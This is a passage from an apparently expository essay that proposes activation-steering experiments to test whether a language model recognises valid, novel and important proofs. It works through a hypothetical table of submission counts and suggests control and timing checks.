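3. In the other half, they add this difference to the flawed proofs, subtract it from the valid ones, and let the model choose again.
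4. They repeat the procedure with the difference between new and known theorems, and then between significant and minor ones.

Suppose there are 100 results of each of three kinds, and that altering the pattern for correctness changes the model's choices like this:

| Result | Submitted before the change | Submitted after the change |
|---|---|---|
| New and valid | 70 | 30 |
| Flawed | 20 | 60 |
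| Known and valid | 68 | 31 |

The first column would show that the model can usually separate valid proofs from flawed ones. The second would show that it relies on the altered pattern to do so. A journal would want only new theorems, but the model submits new and known ones at almost the same rate, so these numbers would not be evidence that it recognises novelty.

Both columns are necessary. Lindsey made models claim that they had chosen a word when they had not, and a researcher could probably make a model submit a flawed proof in the same way. That would show that the pattern influences the decision, but not that it normally distinguishes the model's valid proofs from its flawed ones. The researchers should also add an unrelated pattern of the same size and check that it has little effect. If the model can name the fault in the proofs it rejects, that would be further evidence that it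 responds to the mathematics rather than the style.

Researchers could also estimate when the recognition occurred by changing the activations while the model was finishing the proof in some trials, and only after it had finished in others. If the later change worked just as well, the model probably made its judgement when it had to choose, as Llama did with its verdict on prefilling. If only the earlier change worked, the judgement probably formed as the model completed the proof.

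Importance would again be the hardest property to label. The researchers could start with theorems published after the model's training ended that have since been widely used. The model could not have learned the reputation of these theorems from its training text. If it proved them on its own, its choices between them and equally difficult theorems that nobody has used would be better evidence of judgement than its praise for a famous result.
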